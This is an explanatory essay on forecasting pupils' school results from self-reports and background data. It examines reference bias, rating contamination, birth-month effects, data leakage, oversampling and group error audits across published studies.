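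Comparisons between countries are the least secure. Sideridis and Alghamdi (2026), in *Are PISA 2022 Creativity-Related Self-Reports Comparable Across Education Systems*, examined six scales from PISA, the OECD's survey of fifteen-year-olds, in up to 73 education systems. In their main analysis, requiring equal loadings across systems lowered the CFI, a measure of model fit, by 0.004 to 0.010, and requiring equal intercepts lowered it by 0.015 to 0.078. A method that treats the answers as ordered categories found smaller drops on several scales. But switching between two reasonable methods moved 18% to 53% of systems, depending on the scale, by more than five places in the rankings, which makes the rankings a poor guide to which country's pupils are more creative.

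Results are better within countries. *Socioeconomic Differences in the Use of Self-Regulated Learning Strategies* (Raimondi, Cavicchiolo and colleagues, 2025) used answers from all 261,255 tenth-graders in Italy's national assessment. Its scale of study strategies reached full scalar invariance across low, middle and high socioeconomic groups, and poorer pupils reported using the strategies less. In China, *Effect of Growth Mindset on Mathematics Achievement* (2024) found scalar invariance across sex, school type and socioeconomic group for its measures, including one of the belief that ability can grow. *Cross-cultural validity of the Pediatric Symptom Checklist* (2026) found that a questionnaire on emotional and behavioural symptoms worked the same way for boys and girls in each of five countries, including Ghana and Tanzania. *Achievement Emotions Questionnaire–Elementary School* (2026)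 found that a scale of younger children's feelings about school passed invariance tests across sex, grade and country. It would be wrong to assume that such scales generally mean something different for girls or for poor children.

Passing the test does not rule out every bias, however. Suppose the pupils in one school judge themselves so strictly that they all underrate their self-control by an amount c. Their answers then follow

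answer = intercept + loading × (trait − c) + chance error

The answers would look exactly the same if their self-control really were lower by c. The intercepts and loadings are unchanged, so the scale passes the test, which detects only shifts that affect some items more than their loadings would predict.

### How classmates change the answers

Suppose two pupils, Nina and Rosa, each forget something they need for class about once a week and finish their homework four nights in five. Nina's classmates hardly ever forget anything and always finish their homework, while Rosa's classmates forget things most days and often hand in nothing. When asked to rate their own preparation, homework and concentration from 1 to 5, Nina answers 3 each time and Rosa answers 4. If a model adds five percentage points to the chance of graduating for each point in the average self-control rating, Rosa's forecast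 is five percentage points higher than Nina's, although they behave identically. If Rosa's school is also the weaker one, she probably needs help more than Nina does, but her higher ratings make her less likely to get it.

Psychologists call this reference bias. It does not require anyone to lie, because both girls answered truthfully by the standards they knew.

West and colleagues found signs in Boston that pupils in different schools judge themselves by different standards. Within a school, pupils who rated themselves higher on conscientiousness, self-control and grit had gained more in test scores since fourth grade. When the 32 schools were compared with one another, the relationship disappeared, and most of the estimates turned slightly negative. The contrast was sharpest in five popular charter schools, which are publicly funded but run independently of the district. Their pupils had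 gained 0.67 standard deviations more in mathematics than pupils in ordinary district schools, but rated their self-control 0.23 standard deviations lower.

These charter schools admitted pupils by lottery, so the researchers could compare applicants who won a place with those who lost. Among 200 applicants, each year at a charter school raised mathematics scores by an estimated 0.11 standard deviations and cut absences by 1.4 days a year. It also lowered self-rated self-control by 0.21 and grit by 0.12. If the schools had really made children less self-controlled, one would expect absences to rise. Charter pupils also described their teachers as stricter and more demanding, which fits the idea that they judged themselves by a higher standard.

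The sample was small, and the researchers had to adjust for lottery winners' lower starting test scores. Lira, O'Brien and colleagues (2022) later used a much larger sample in *Large studies reveal how reference bias limits policy applications of self-report measures*, with records of 206,589 pupils in 562 Mexican high schools that had taken part in a national survey two years running. Comparing the two year groups in each school controlled for lasting differences between schools. Pupils with better marks rated their grit higher (standardised coefficient 0.43), but the better their schoolmates' marks, the lower they rated it (−0.25).

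In a second study, of 21,818 American pupils, researchers used class schedules to identify who shared lessons. Pupils whose classmates had high marks rated themselves as slightly less conscientious, while the marks of schoolmates in other classes made no difference. The researchers also asked pupils how long someone had probably worked if he said he had done "a lot of homework". Pupils with stronger classmates gave longer times, and schoolmates in other classes again made no difference. Differences between whole schools do not easily explain these results, but the results do not prove that classmates set the standard, because pupils with high standards may choose harder classes.

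The third study followed 1,278 final-year pupils at 15 charter high schools for six years to see who finished college. The pupils rated their own grit and self-control, and 802 of them also did a computer task that counted how many simple subtraction problems they solved when they could play games or watch videos instead. In the table, a figure above 1 means that a higher score went with better odds of a degree, and a figure below 1 means the opposite.

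| Measure | Pupils in the same school | Schools compared with each other |
|---|---|---|
| Self-control questionnaire | 1.17 | 0.64 |
| Grit questionnaire | 1.18 | 0.68 |
| Subtraction task | 1.17 | 1.58 |

All three measures worked about equally well within a school. Between schools, the questionnaires, but not the task, predicted in the wrong direction. With only 15 schools, some other difference between them could have caused this reversal, but the reversal matches what West and colleagues found.

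Reference bias is fairly small for one child. Lira and colleagues estimate that a pupil whose peers achieve one standard deviation above average rates herself 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations lower, which is well below the chance error in either Boston scale. But averaging over a school cancels out most of the chance error and leaves the reference bias, which shifts everyone's answers in the same direction. A district that used these scores to decide which schools needed counsellors could therefore rank them in reverse order of need.

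No remedy is fully satisfactory. Researchers can ask pupils to rate fictional characters and use those ratings to adjust for how strictly each pupil judges, but this takes time, requires good reading and does not always work. They can also ask how often a pupil does something instead of what she is like. The Boston self-control scale used such questions, with answers from "almost never" to "at least once a day", and still showed the same paradox. Tasks avoid self-judgement but are much noisier than questionnaires. A model could use each pupil's score relative to her school's average, but this would remove any real difference between schools along with the bias.

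Comparing a pupil with herself a year earlier may also help. *Are changes in reported social emotional skills just noise* (Kanopka et al., 2024) found that changes in a pupil's answers are correlated with changes in her attendance and test scores. However, a pupil who moves to a stricter school may still report a drop in her skills that has not happened.

### What traits add once a school knows past marks

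Conscientiousness, the tendency to be organised, responsible and hard-working, is the personality trait most closely linked to marks. *A meta-analysis of the five-factor model of personality and academic performance* (Poropat, 2009) combined samples of up to 70,000 students and found a correlation of about 0.2 between conscientiousness and marks, largely independent of intelligence. *Big Five personality traits and academic performance* (Mammadov, 2022) combined samples totalling 413,074 students and found that cognitive ability and the five main personality traits together explained 28% of the variation in performance. Conscientiousness accounted for about 8 of those 28 percentage points.

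A link of that size is little help in predicting one child's performance, and much of the information overlaps with school records. Pupils who have been conscientious for years usually have better marks, so a model that includes those marks already uses part of the information. Poropat found that conscientiousness still helped to forecast university results after allowing for school results, about as much as intelligence did. In Boston, West and colleagues report correlations with mathematics gains since fourth grade of 0.11 for conscientiousness, 0.08 for self-control, 0.12 for grit and 0.22 for growth mindset, the belief that ability can improve with effort. The growth mindset scale also showed little sign of reference bias, perhaps because pupils report what they believe about intelligence and not how well they behave.

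Those gains are over forecasts based on test scores from four years earlier, but most schools have more recent scores. In *Using a survey of social and emotional learning and school climate*, Kautz, Feeney and colleagues (2021) tested the more realistic case, using survey answers from 30,462 pupils in Washington, DC. Self-management was the trait most closely related to later results. But the survey added little accuracy to forecasts that already used earlier results, attendance and demographic data, and the researchers concluded that the district did not need it to identify pupils at risk. The answers might still help staff choose what kind of help to offer, but that use needs its own evidence.

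### When the person who marks also rates

In *Predicting Student Academic Performance* (2025), Taher Mazandarani, Zand and colleagues forecast pupils' average marks at one prominent Iranian school. Their forecasts accounted for 87% of the variation in marks (an R-squared of 0.87), which looks remarkably high against this background. The most important features included interest in studying, quality of homework, self-regulation and contentment. The researchers conclude that personality traits matter more to performance than family background.

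Whether the measures mean the same for every child depends on who supplied the ratings. Pupils, parents and teachers all filled in questionnaires, but the article does not specify who rated which item, or whether they did so before the marks were awarded. Teachers probably judged "The quality of doing homework", and homework often counts towards the mark. "Academic level", another of the top four features, seems to describe the marks themselves.

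If a teacher who gives a pupil's marks also rates her traits, the teacher's opinion of her enters both the feature and the target. Researchers call this contamination. Suppose self-control and achievement each have a variance of 1 and correlate 0.2, and that the teacher's general liking for a pupil, unrelated to either, has a variance of 0.5. If this liking is added to both the rating and the mark, their correlation becomes

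(0.2 + 0.5) / (1 + 0.5) = 0.47

The rating now appears to forecast marks more than twice as well, although it measures self-control less accurately than before. Its correlation with an anonymous exam would be only 0.16. As with any biased target, an audit against the teacher's own marks would not reveal the problem.

The 0.87 is also less convincing because the test set contained only 140 records from a single school, and because the survey was repeated over several years, so the same child may have appeared in both the training and test data. The ratings may still be useful. Lira and colleagues note that teachers' ratings are more reliable than pupils' own and forecast later outcomes better, possibly because teachers have seen many more children. To separate teachers' insight from the influence of marks and ratings on each other, a school would need ratings made before the marks, by someone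 who does not award them, and an outcome marked by someone who does not know the pupils.

### What happens when the answers count

Most of these studies used questionnaires that had no consequences for the pupils. In *Measurement Matters*, Duckworth and Yeager (2015) judged that no available measure of such qualities was suitable for comparing schools in accountability systems. KUER (2015), a public radio station, reported Duckworth's worry that staff might press pupils to misrepresent themselves to make a teacher or school look better. The US government had already approved a Californian plan in 2013 in which test-based results made up only 60% of a school's rating and pupils' self-reports contributed to the rest.

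Pupils have their own reasons to distort their answers. If a low self-control score leads to a meeting with parents, a child who realises this will claim more self-control. If every pupil exaggerates by half a point, the ranking, and so the AUC, stays the same, but all the forecasts become too optimistic. If only the children who understand the purpose exaggerate, the ranking changes too, and those who answered honestly are more likely to be flagged. A model fitted to answers from before the scores had consequences cannot correct for either kind of exaggeration. AERA's *Researchers Urge Caution in Using Measures of Students' "Non-Cognitive" Skills* (2015) reports that Duckworth and Yeager also advised caution about diagnosing individual children with such measures, and an individual risk score comes close to a diagnosis.

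Other pupils do not answer at all. The Boston sample had mathematics scores 0.24 standard deviations above the city average, partly because pupils had to be in school on the day of data collection and return a consent form. In Washington, nearly a quarter of pupils in the relevant grades answered in neither year. Researchers can correct an average by giving more weight to under-represented kinds of pupils, but this does not produce a score for a missing child. The Iranian team filled the remaining gaps with the average answer, which in an early warning system would make a pupil who never turns up look typical on every trait.

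### Born in the wrong month

Within a normal year group, the oldest child is almost a year older than the youngest, which is a large part of a child's life at the start of school. Bedard and Dhuey (2006), in *The Persistence of Early Childhood Maturity*, compared pupils across a range of countries and found that the youngest were 4 to 12 percentiles behind the oldest in fourth grade and 2 to 9 behind in eighth. In England, where the school year starts in September, Crawford, Dearden and Greaves (2013) found in *When You Are Born Matters* that August-born pupils were 6.4 percentage points less likely than September-born pupils to get five good passes in the national exams at sixteen.

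Birth month also affects adults' psychological assessments of children. Elder (2010), in *The importance of relative standards in ADHD diagnoses*, compared American children born just before and just after the cut-off date for starting school. About 8.4% of those born in the month before it, usually the youngest in their class, had a diagnosis of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), against 5.1% of those born in the month after. Birth date strongly affected teachers' ratings of the symptoms but had little effect on parents' ratings. The likely reason is reference bias, since teachers compare a child with older classmates and parents mostly do not. A model that uses an ADHD diagnosis or a teacher's rating of attention is therefore partly using birth month, even if birth month is not one of its inputs.

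Adding birth month to a model can raise or lower a child's forecast, depending on whether the model also includes earlier test scores. Suppose being the youngest in the year lowers a child's score by 8 marks at seven and 3 marks at sixteen, and that nothing else changes. An August-born girl, the youngest in her year, and a September-born girl, the oldest, both score 50 at seven. At sixteen the September-born girl still scores 50, but the August-born girl scores 55 because her disadvantage has shrunk by 5 marks. A model that uses their scores at seven but not their birth months would forecast something in between for both, too low for the August-born girl and too high for the September-born girl. Adding birth month corrects this and raises the August-born girl's forecast. In a model with no earlier test scores, adding birth month lowers her forecast, leaving it 3 marks below the September-born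 girl's, because August-born children do worse on average.

Crawford and colleagues proposed adjusting test scores for age. Whether that is fair depends on what the school is deciding. If it is choosing classes for seven-year-olds, comparing each child with others of exactly her age seems right, since otherwise the school may hold back a child for being young. For a reading programme, the unadjusted score is more useful, because a six-year-old who cannot yet read the class's books needs help even if she reads well for her age. A system that forecasts age-adjusted results would also miss some August-born pupils who are going to fail the real exam.

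### Old for the grade

Being older than the whole year group is a different signal, and usually a bad one, because it often means the pupil has repeated a year. The ages of the Italian tenth-graders that Raimondi and colleagues studied mix the two signals. The standard deviation was 0.76 years, but it would be about 0.29 if births were spread evenly over the year and every pupil were in the normal grade. Birth month can therefore account for only about a seventh of the variance in age (0.29²/0.76²), and most of the rest must come from pupils outside their normal year group.

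In a simple model with one weight for age, that weight will therefore mostly reflect the pupils who repeated a year. If it lowers the forecast by ten percentage points for each extra year, the oldest children in the normal year group will get forecasts about nine points lower than the youngest, although the oldest tend to do slightly better. Entering two features, months of age within the normal year group and whether a pupil is outside it, avoids this mistake.

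Pupils can be overage for their grade for different reasons. Ruth, the invented eighth-grader, is overage because she repeated an early grade. A classmate of the same age might be overage because her family moved from abroad and the school placed her a year down while she learned English. If most overage pupils in the old records had failed a year, the classmate gets a poor forecast based on their results. Schools also differ in how readily they make children repeat. Where repeating is common, the overage group includes children who would have moved up elsewhere, so the flag indicates a milder problem. Raimondi and colleagues note that poorer pupils are more likely to be behind their normal grade, so the flag is also a proxy for poverty.

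Unlike the youngest child in a class, Ruth will not outgrow being overage, so the flag will stay on her record however well she does now. A school could instead record why a child is overage, separating a recent failure from one in first grade or from a late arrival. It could also check whether the flag improves a forecast that already uses current marks, attendance and behaviour, since in Philadelphia being overage was mostly a proxy for those.

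## How much personal data add to accuracy

Even a questionnaire score that means the same for every child improves a forecast only if it adds information missing from the school's records. Researchers test this by fitting models with and without personal data to the records of some former pupils, then comparing the models' errors in forecasting the results of others. In most of these tests, personal data add little accuracy once the model has recent marks.

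### Two schools in Portugal

Many of the tests use the same dataset, which Cortez and Silva collected in 2005-06 at two public secondary schools in Portugal's Alentejo region and described in *Using Data Mining to Predict Secondary School Student Performance* (2008). The schools' paper records held only absences and the marks for each of the year's three periods, so the researchers added a 37-question survey, which 788 pupils answered in class. They could match 677 of these pupils to their marks.

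The questionnaire covered parents' education and jobs, whether the parents lived together, and how well the family got on. It also covered age, travel time, past failures, plans for higher education, drinking on workdays and at weekends, going out, and whether the pupil was in a romantic relationship. The researchers dropped the question on family income because too few pupils answered it.

The mathematics file has 395 records and the Portuguese-language file has 649. These 1,044 records come from at most 677 pupils, so at least 367 pupils appear in both files. The dataset has been free to download since 2014 as the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Student Performance* (2014), and it remains popular partly because open data about schoolchildren are rare.

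Marks run from 0 to 20, with 10 as the pass mark, and the third-period mark is the final one. Cortez and Silva compared four kinds of model with a simple rule that forecasts a pass for any pupil whose latest mark was a pass, or for everyone when there are no marks yet. The table gives the percentage of correct forecasts.

| Marks available | Mathematics: simple rule | Mathematics: best model | Portuguese: simple rule | Portuguese: best model |
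|---|---|---|---|---|
| First and second period | 91.9 | 91.2 | 89.7 | 93.0 |
| First period only | 83.8 | 83.1 | 87.5 | 90.1 |
| None | 67.1 | 70.6 | 84.6 | 85.0 |

In mathematics, no model using all the personal data was more accurate than predicting that each pupil would repeat their latest result. In Portuguese, the best models beat that prediction by about three percentage points. Without using marks, the best mathematics model was correct for 14 more pupils out of 395 than a forecast that everyone would pass. In Portuguese, the gain was about three pupils out of 649.

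Pass or fail is a crude target, and the models look better when they forecast the mark itself. A common measure for this is R-squared:

R² = 1 − (the model's squared errors) / (squared errors from giving everyone the average)

R² is 0 for a model that does no better than predicting the average and 1 for a perfect model. The errors that Cortez and Silva report imply an R² of about 0.28 in mathematics and 0.32 in Portuguese for the best models without period marks. With both period marks, these rise to 0.85 and 0.83, but using the second-period mark alone as the prediction gives 0.81 and 0.83.

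Even the 0.28 and 0.32 depend heavily on school records. The models without period marks could still use past failures, absences and whether the school gave the pupil extra support, and past failures were always the most important feature. Cohausz and colleagues later pooled the two files and used only demographic features, such as sex, age, address and family. Their better model cut the typical error from 3.86 marks to 3.76, an R² of about 0.05.

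### Later work on the same pupils

Newer methods have done little to change this. *Investigating the Efficacy and Interpretability of ML Classifiers for Student Performance Prediction* (2026) compared eight of them (including random forests, which average many decision trees, and several neural networks) on the same data, testing each on 50 random splits of the pupils. The most elaborate neural network did worst, and in some splits it ranked pupils worse than guessing would. In predicting who would pass mathematics, one of the best methods gave almost all its weight to one of 45 features, the second-period mark.

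Without the two period marks, performance fell sharply and varied more from split to split. In Portuguese, the AUC fell but the F-score stayed high. The F-score combines the share of forecast passes that are right with the share of actual passes that the model finds. Because 85% of pupils pass Portuguese, a model that forecasts a pass for nearly everyone can have a high F-score, as well as high plain accuracy.

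Kesgin, Kiraz and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Performance*, report an accuracy of 96.2% with the period marks and substantially lower performance without them. The 96.2% comes from a test on 79 pupils, in which the model forecast 76 results correctly. With so few pupils, its true accuracy could plausibly be from 89% to 99%. This range includes the 91.9% that Cortez and Silva got in mathematics by using the second-period result as the forecast.

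A few hundred pupils are enough to show that marks from earlier in the year forecast the final mark, because the relationship is so strong, but too few to measure a small contribution from a parent's job or a pupil's drinking. Only about 130 pupils in the mathematics file failed, and far fewer of those had a mother who worked in health care, for example. Repeating the random splits doesn't solve this, since every split reuses the same pupils. Cortez and Silva's confidence intervals, often only a few tenths of a percentage point wide, show how much the result depends on how the pupils were split, and give little indication of how well the model would do with other pupils. In a new sample of 395, chance alone could easily move an accuracy of 92% by two or three percentage points either way.

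### Taking background out

The most direct way to find out what personal data contribute is to refit the model without them. Cohausz and colleagues did this for a 2023 conference paper and extended the work a year later to cover gaps between groups. Besides the Portuguese files and the Colombian engineering students, they used data on 480 school pupils, mostly in Kuwait and Jordan, and on 22,437 adults taking online courses in Britain. The last two datasets include detailed records of activity, such as raising a hand in class or clicking on course pages.

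They compared a linear method with XGBoost, which builds decision trees one after another so that each corrects the errors of those before it. The table gives the XGBoost results as typical errors for the first two datasets (lower is better) and as F-scores averaged over the possible outcomes for the other two (higher is better). "Study data" means marks and activity.

| Dataset | No features | Demographic only | Study data only | Both |
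|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colombian engineers (error) | 23.11 | 20.43 | 14.39 | 14.28 |
| Portuguese pupils (error) | 3.86 | 3.83 | 1.49 | 1.54 |
| Kuwait and Jordan (F-score) | 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| British online learners (F-score) | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

Demographic features help predict performance in two of the four datasets. Among the Colombian students, they give an R² of about 0.22 on their own. But study data alone give 0.61, and adding the demographic features raises this to only 0.62. For the Portuguese pupils, adding them makes the forecasts very slightly worse, which could easily be due to chance.

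This is probably because past marks already reflect the effects of background. Cohausz and colleagues cite work by Sweeney and others in which demographic data mattered more early on, before students had many marks. A primary school may have no test results for its new five-year-olds, whereas a high school with eight years of records usually lacks marks only for pupils who have just arrived from elsewhere.

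The comparison has two weaknesses. The Kuwait and Jordan dataset is too small to detect a small gain, so finding no significant difference there doesn't rule out a gain. The result also depends on which features count as demographic. Cohausz and colleagues classed parents' participation, such as whether they answered a school survey, as "other". Adding the "other" features to the Kuwait and Jordan dataset raised the F-score from 0.75 to 0.78. Some of that gain may come from information about the family, although the group also includes the subject and the school term.

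### What remains after removal

When Cohausz and colleagues left the demographic features in, the models used them even where they did not improve accuracy. In the Portuguese data, these features made up 26% of XGBoost's total feature importance. This can happen because marks and background carry some of the same information, so a model can rely on either and be equally accurate. Two equally accurate models can therefore make different predictions for the same child.

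Cohausz and colleagues also tried to measure how many forecasts depend on background by deleting the demographic terms from a fitted linear model and counting the forecasts that changed. A third changed in the British data and 11% in the Kuwait and Jordan data. Fewer would probably change in practice, because a school that dropped these features would refit the remaining weights, which the researchers did not do.

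Refitting the models without the demographic features left most group gaps in place. Cohausz and colleagues measured each gap by dividing the lowest group's rate of favourable forecasts by the highest group's, so 1 means equal rates. When the model predicted a mark, they compared average forecasts instead. Without the demographic features, the XGBoost ratio, averaged over all of those features, was still 0.90 for the Colombian students and 0.87 for the Portuguese pupils. It rose from 0.79 to 0.82 for the British learners. The only large change was in the Kuwait and Jordan data, where the ratio rose from 0.42 to 0.59.

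Some gaps are wider than these averages show. Without any demographic features, the ratio was still 0.74 between age groups in Portugal and 0.33 between places of birth in the Kuwait and Jordan data. Removing these features can even widen a gap, as it did between Portuguese pupils with different journeys to school, where the ratio fell from 0.87 to about 0.80.

By a common rule of thumb, a ratio of 0.8 or more is acceptable, but that rule was meant for rates and is too lenient for average marks. If one group's average forecast is 9.5 and another's is 11, the ratio is 0.86, although the first average is a fail and the second a pass. A low ratio does not prove that the forecasts are wrong. Some Portuguese pupils were as old as 22, and many of the oldest had presumably repeated years, so lower forecasts for them may be accurate. A separate comparison with the actual results is needed to check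 whether the errors also differ between groups.

### Forty-two per cent of the variance

Some studies find a much larger role for personal data. *A Machine-Learning Approach to Predicting the Achievement of Australian Students* (Khine, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports that "contextual variables" account for 42% of the variance in individual pupils' mathematics scores. Differences between pupils are often harder to predict than differences between schools. The data cover 13,437 fifteen-year-olds in 743 Australian schools who took part in PISA 2022.

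The model used ten features. One was an index of the family's economic, social and cultural status. Five covered the pupil's view of her school, including whether she felt safe there and whether her teachers supported her. The other four were perseverance, cooperation, emotional control and mathematics self-efficacy (a pupil's confidence that she can do mathematics). With only self-efficacy, family status and relations with teachers, the model still explained 40%.

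An R² of 0.42 leaves large errors for individual children. The typical error is proportional to the square root of the unexplained share of the variance, and √0.58 is 0.76, so the error falls by only about a quarter. On the PISA scale, where the average forecast was about 496 points, it fell from roughly 95 points to 72.

The questionnaire and the test belong to the same survey, so the 42% is not a forecast either. A pupil who has had good mathematics marks for years will probably say that she is confident in mathematics, so this confidence, the most important feature, is partly her own report of how well she does. The model also had no earlier marks, so the result doesn't show how much these answers would add to what a school already knows. The Washington, DC survey did test this and found that they added little.

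### The Fragile Families Challenge

A much larger collection of family data did worse at a real forecast. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg, Kindel and colleagues, 2020) describes the attempt, which used a long-running study of American children born in large cities around 2000, many of them to unmarried parents. The study had 12,942 variables on 4,242 families, collected between the child's birth and the age of nine.

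The organisers invited researchers to forecast six outcomes at age fifteen, including the child's average school marks. Teams received the outcomes for half of the families to fit their models. The organisers used another eighth to score forecasts on a public leaderboard and kept the remaining three eighths hidden for the final test. 160 teams submitted usable forecasts, many of them made with machine learning.

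The best R² for school marks was only about 0.2, so the typical error was about a tenth smaller than if every child had been predicted to get the average mark. The best entry did only slightly better than the organisers' simple regression, which used four variables: the mother's race, education and marital status, and one measure from age nine related to the outcome. The teams also tended to be wrong about the same children, whatever method they used, which suggests that the choice of algorithm was not the problem.

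Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024) looked for the reasons in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*. They interviewed 40 of the families and used a standard result that splits a model's average squared error into two parts:

average squared error = irreducible error + learning error

Irreducible error is the variation in marks among children whose recorded data are identical. If two such children have average marks of 2 and 3, the best forecast any algorithm can make from those data is 2.5 for both, which is wrong by half a point for each child. The interviews suggested several sources of this error, including events after the last survey, circumstances the survey never asked about, and answers too coarse to capture what had happened in a family.

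Learning error is the difference between the model's forecast and the best possible forecast from the same variables. It arises because the model learns from a limited number of families. Collecting more variables can reduce the error that remains even in the best possible forecast, but it can also increase learning error, because the model has more possible patterns to learn from the same families. With about 2,100 families and nearly 13,000 variables, many patterns will appear by chance.

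A school might forecast better than the low R² suggests, because contest entrants had to predict marks six years ahead without the yearly marks that a school has. The result is still strong evidence against the idea that enough detail about a child's family can replace those marks. It is also more trustworthy than most results in this field because the organisers kept the final outcomes hidden.

### How tests come out too well

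A single team working with a public dataset has all the outcomes from the beginning, so it has to protect itself against several mistakes.

Leakage means that a model gets information in a test that it would not have in real use. Whether an earlier mark counts as leakage depends on when the school needs the forecast. Second-period marks are legitimate if staff will act after the second period, but they can't help staff who must choose pupils for tutoring in the autumn. Kesgin and colleagues acknowledge that their result with period marks may not be realistic for early help. Absences, the second most important feature when Cortez and Silva forecast mathematics marks, can also cause leakage. If the count covers the whole year, it includes days after the second-period marks came out.

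The same pupil can also appear in both the training and the test data. Cohausz and colleagues pooled the two Portuguese files, in which at least 367 pupils have two records, and they describe no step to keep a pupil's records together. They tested on a fifth of the data at a time, so when one of these records was in the test data, the other was usually in the training data. A flexible model could then match the two records by the pupil's age, address and parents' jobs, and use her result in one subject to predict her result in the other. This would make personal features look more useful than they are, but they still added nothing to accuracy, so the problem does not weaken the main finding.

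Tuning a model on the test data inflates its reported accuracy. Researchers often try many models and settings, and if they report the best score on the test pupils, part of that score is luck. Suppose twenty models are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent. On a test of 79 pupils, the best of the twenty will on average score about 96%. Real models make many of the same errors, so the inflation is usually smaller. Cohausz and colleagues avoided it by choosing settings within the training data and keeping the test pupils for the end.

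The cut-off needs the same care. Kesgin and colleagues lowered theirs from 0.5 to 0.25 because that gave the best F-score, but they do not say which pupils they used to choose it. If they used the test pupils, the improved score is too high.

When few pupils fail, researchers sometimes oversample them by adding artificial ones. A common method, SMOTE, creates a failing pupil whose values lie between those of two similar pupils who failed. From one pupil with 10 absences and a mark of 7 and another with 14 absences and a mark of 8, it might create a pupil with 12 absences and a mark of 7.5. If researchers do this before dividing the data, one of the real pupils may go into the test set while the artificial pupil based partly on her data goes into the training set.

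Kesgin and colleagues state that they oversampled only the training data, which is the correct procedure. However, the counts they give before oversampling, 271 passes and 124 fails, add up to all 395 records, and the training set had only 316. This may be a reporting error, but it leaves some doubt about whether they split the data before oversampling. If they oversampled first, the test set would include artificial records. Balancing the full dataset takes 147 artificial fails, so more than half of the fails would be artificial.

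Testing on balanced data also understates how many of a tool's flags are wrong. Suppose a tool catches 80% of failing pupils and wrongly flags 10% of the others. If half of the pupils fail, 11% of its flags are wrong, but if 15% fail, as in Portuguese, 41% are wrong.

Oversampling distorts the forecasts even when it is done correctly. The odds of passing are 271 to 124, or about 2.2 to 1, among the real pupils, but 1 to 1 in the balanced training data. A pupil whose real chance of passing is 50% will therefore get a forecast of about 31%. This probably explains why Kesgin and colleagues' best cut-off was so far below 0.5. A school that showed parents the uncorrected forecasts would wrongly tell many of them that their children were likely to fail. The 2026 comparison of eight methods did not use oversampling, because with so little data it can create combinations of features that no real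 pupil has.

Cortez and Silva, Kesgin and colleagues, and Khine and colleagues all divided their pupils at random into training and test groups, and none tested a model in another school or year. Their results show how well a model predicts for new pupils from the same schools in the same year. A school that buys a forecasting tool needs to know how well it predicts for next year's pupils, often in a place from which the developers had no data.

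In the Portuguese data, which of the two schools a pupil attended was one of the most important features for predicting a pass in Portuguese, at up to 13% of the total importance. The feature has only two values, and neither applies to a third school. Other features would still apply there but might mean something different. A journey to school of over an hour may be a sign of rural poverty in Alentejo, but in a large city it may mean the family chose a distant school with a good reputation. Personal features are probably more likely to change meaning in this way than marks in the same subject, because their link to results depends on local circumstances.

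A better test is to fit the model on some schools and try it on others, or to fit it on earlier year groups and try it on later ones. With two schools, a researcher could make the school comparison only once in each direction, and two results are too few to show how much the model's performance usually drops.

### What feature-importance charts measure

Many of these studies end with a chart that ranks features by importance. For a linear model, importance may be the size of each feature's weight. For decision trees, it is often how much the splits on a feature improve the fit. Another popular method, SHAP, divides each forecast among the features according to how much the forecast changes as each feature is added, averaged over the different orders of adding them. All of these measures describe how a particular model arrives at its forecasts, but they don't show what would happen to a pupil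 if a feature changed.

A high rank doesn't show that the model needs the feature. Suppose a file contains the number of past failures twice, under two names, and each failure should lower the forecast by two marks. A linear model can give the two copies weights of −2 and 0, −1 and −1, or 0 and −2. The forecasts are identical, but charts of feature importance would divide the importance differently between the copies in each case. The same problem arises when features overlap only partly, which is how demographic data could get 26% of the importance in the Portuguese model without making it more accurate. Cohausz and colleagues therefore recommend checking whether a model does as well without a feature before calling the feature useful.

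Different models also rank the predictors differently. *Investigating the Efficacy and Interpretability of ML Classifiers for Student Performance Prediction* found that, without the period marks, one method forecast passing Portuguese mainly from parents' jobs in teaching and health care and from extra support, while two others relied mainly on past failures. The author treats these as complementary views and suggests that the method that favoured family background is more suitable for planning early help, although schools cannot change parents' jobs. All the models were much less accurate without the period marks, so the differences between them may partly be noise.

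The direction of an effect can also mislead. In one pupil's forecast from Kesgin and colleagues, getting extra support from the school pushed the model towards "fail", probably because schools give support to pupils who are already struggling. A head teacher who concluded from this that support causes failure would cancel it. Having a mother who teaches also pushed that pupil's forecast towards "fail", but in one of Cortez and Silva's decision trees it changed a borderline pupil's forecast to a pass.

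Khine and colleagues found that a stronger sense of belonging at school lowered the forecast mathematics score, and suggested that too much belonging might make pupils feel less accountable. A simpler explanation may be that belonging overlaps with confidence, safety and relations with teachers, which the model already took into account. The negative effect therefore describes pupils who feel they belong more than would be expected from their other answers, and these pupils may be unusual.

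They also recommend using such charts to decide how to help individual pupils. One pupil had a forecast of 413, against an average of 496. According to the chart, low confidence in mathematics, poor relations with teachers and not feeling safe had lowered her forecast. Help with any of these may be worthwhile for its own sake. But if her confidence is low because she can't do fractions, encouragement might raise her questionnaire answer, and therefore her forecast, without teaching her fractions. To learn whether building confidence improves mathematics, a school would have to try it with some pupils and not others, ideally chosen at random, and compare their test results.

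## How errors differ between groups of pupils

A model that forecasts well on average can still be wrong more often about one group of pupils than another, or predict results that are too high for one group and too low for another. To audit a model for these differences, researchers run the finished model on pupils whose results they already know and compare its errors across groups, such as boys and girls or richer and poorer pupils.

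### Slicing the test set

The usual method, called slicing, is to divide the test pupils into groups and calculate the same measures for each. Overall accuracy alone is a poor guide because it does not distinguish between types of error. Suppose a model is wrong about 20 of every 100 pupils in each of two groups. Its accuracy is 80% in both, even if most errors in one group are false alarms, which flag pupils who do not need help, and most in the other are missed pupils, who need help but do not get it.

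There is some evidence that forecasting errors differ by race in American secondary schools. *Racial Bias in Machine Learning Algorithms in Secondary Mathematics Education*, a thesis from the University of California, Los Angeles, reports models whose accuracy looked fair across racial groups. But the models too often forecast good twelfth-grade mathematics results for White and Asian pupils who then did badly, and they underestimated Black and Hispanic pupils. In *Who Gets the Benefit of the Doubt?*, Jeong, Wu and colleagues found a similar pattern in two datasets of middle- and high-school pupils, with Native American pupils also among those underestimated.

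Black and Hispanic pupils could lose places in advanced mathematics because of such forecasts. But differences in base rates between groups can produce this pattern of errors even when a score is well calibrated, so the pattern doesn't prove that the models process any pupil's record incorrectly.

Models can also discriminate by characteristics other than race. *Using Machine Learning to Advance High School Dropout Prediction and Prevention* tested models that identify pupils at risk of dropping out of high school, and found that most tended to discriminate by English proficiency, disability and economic disadvantage.

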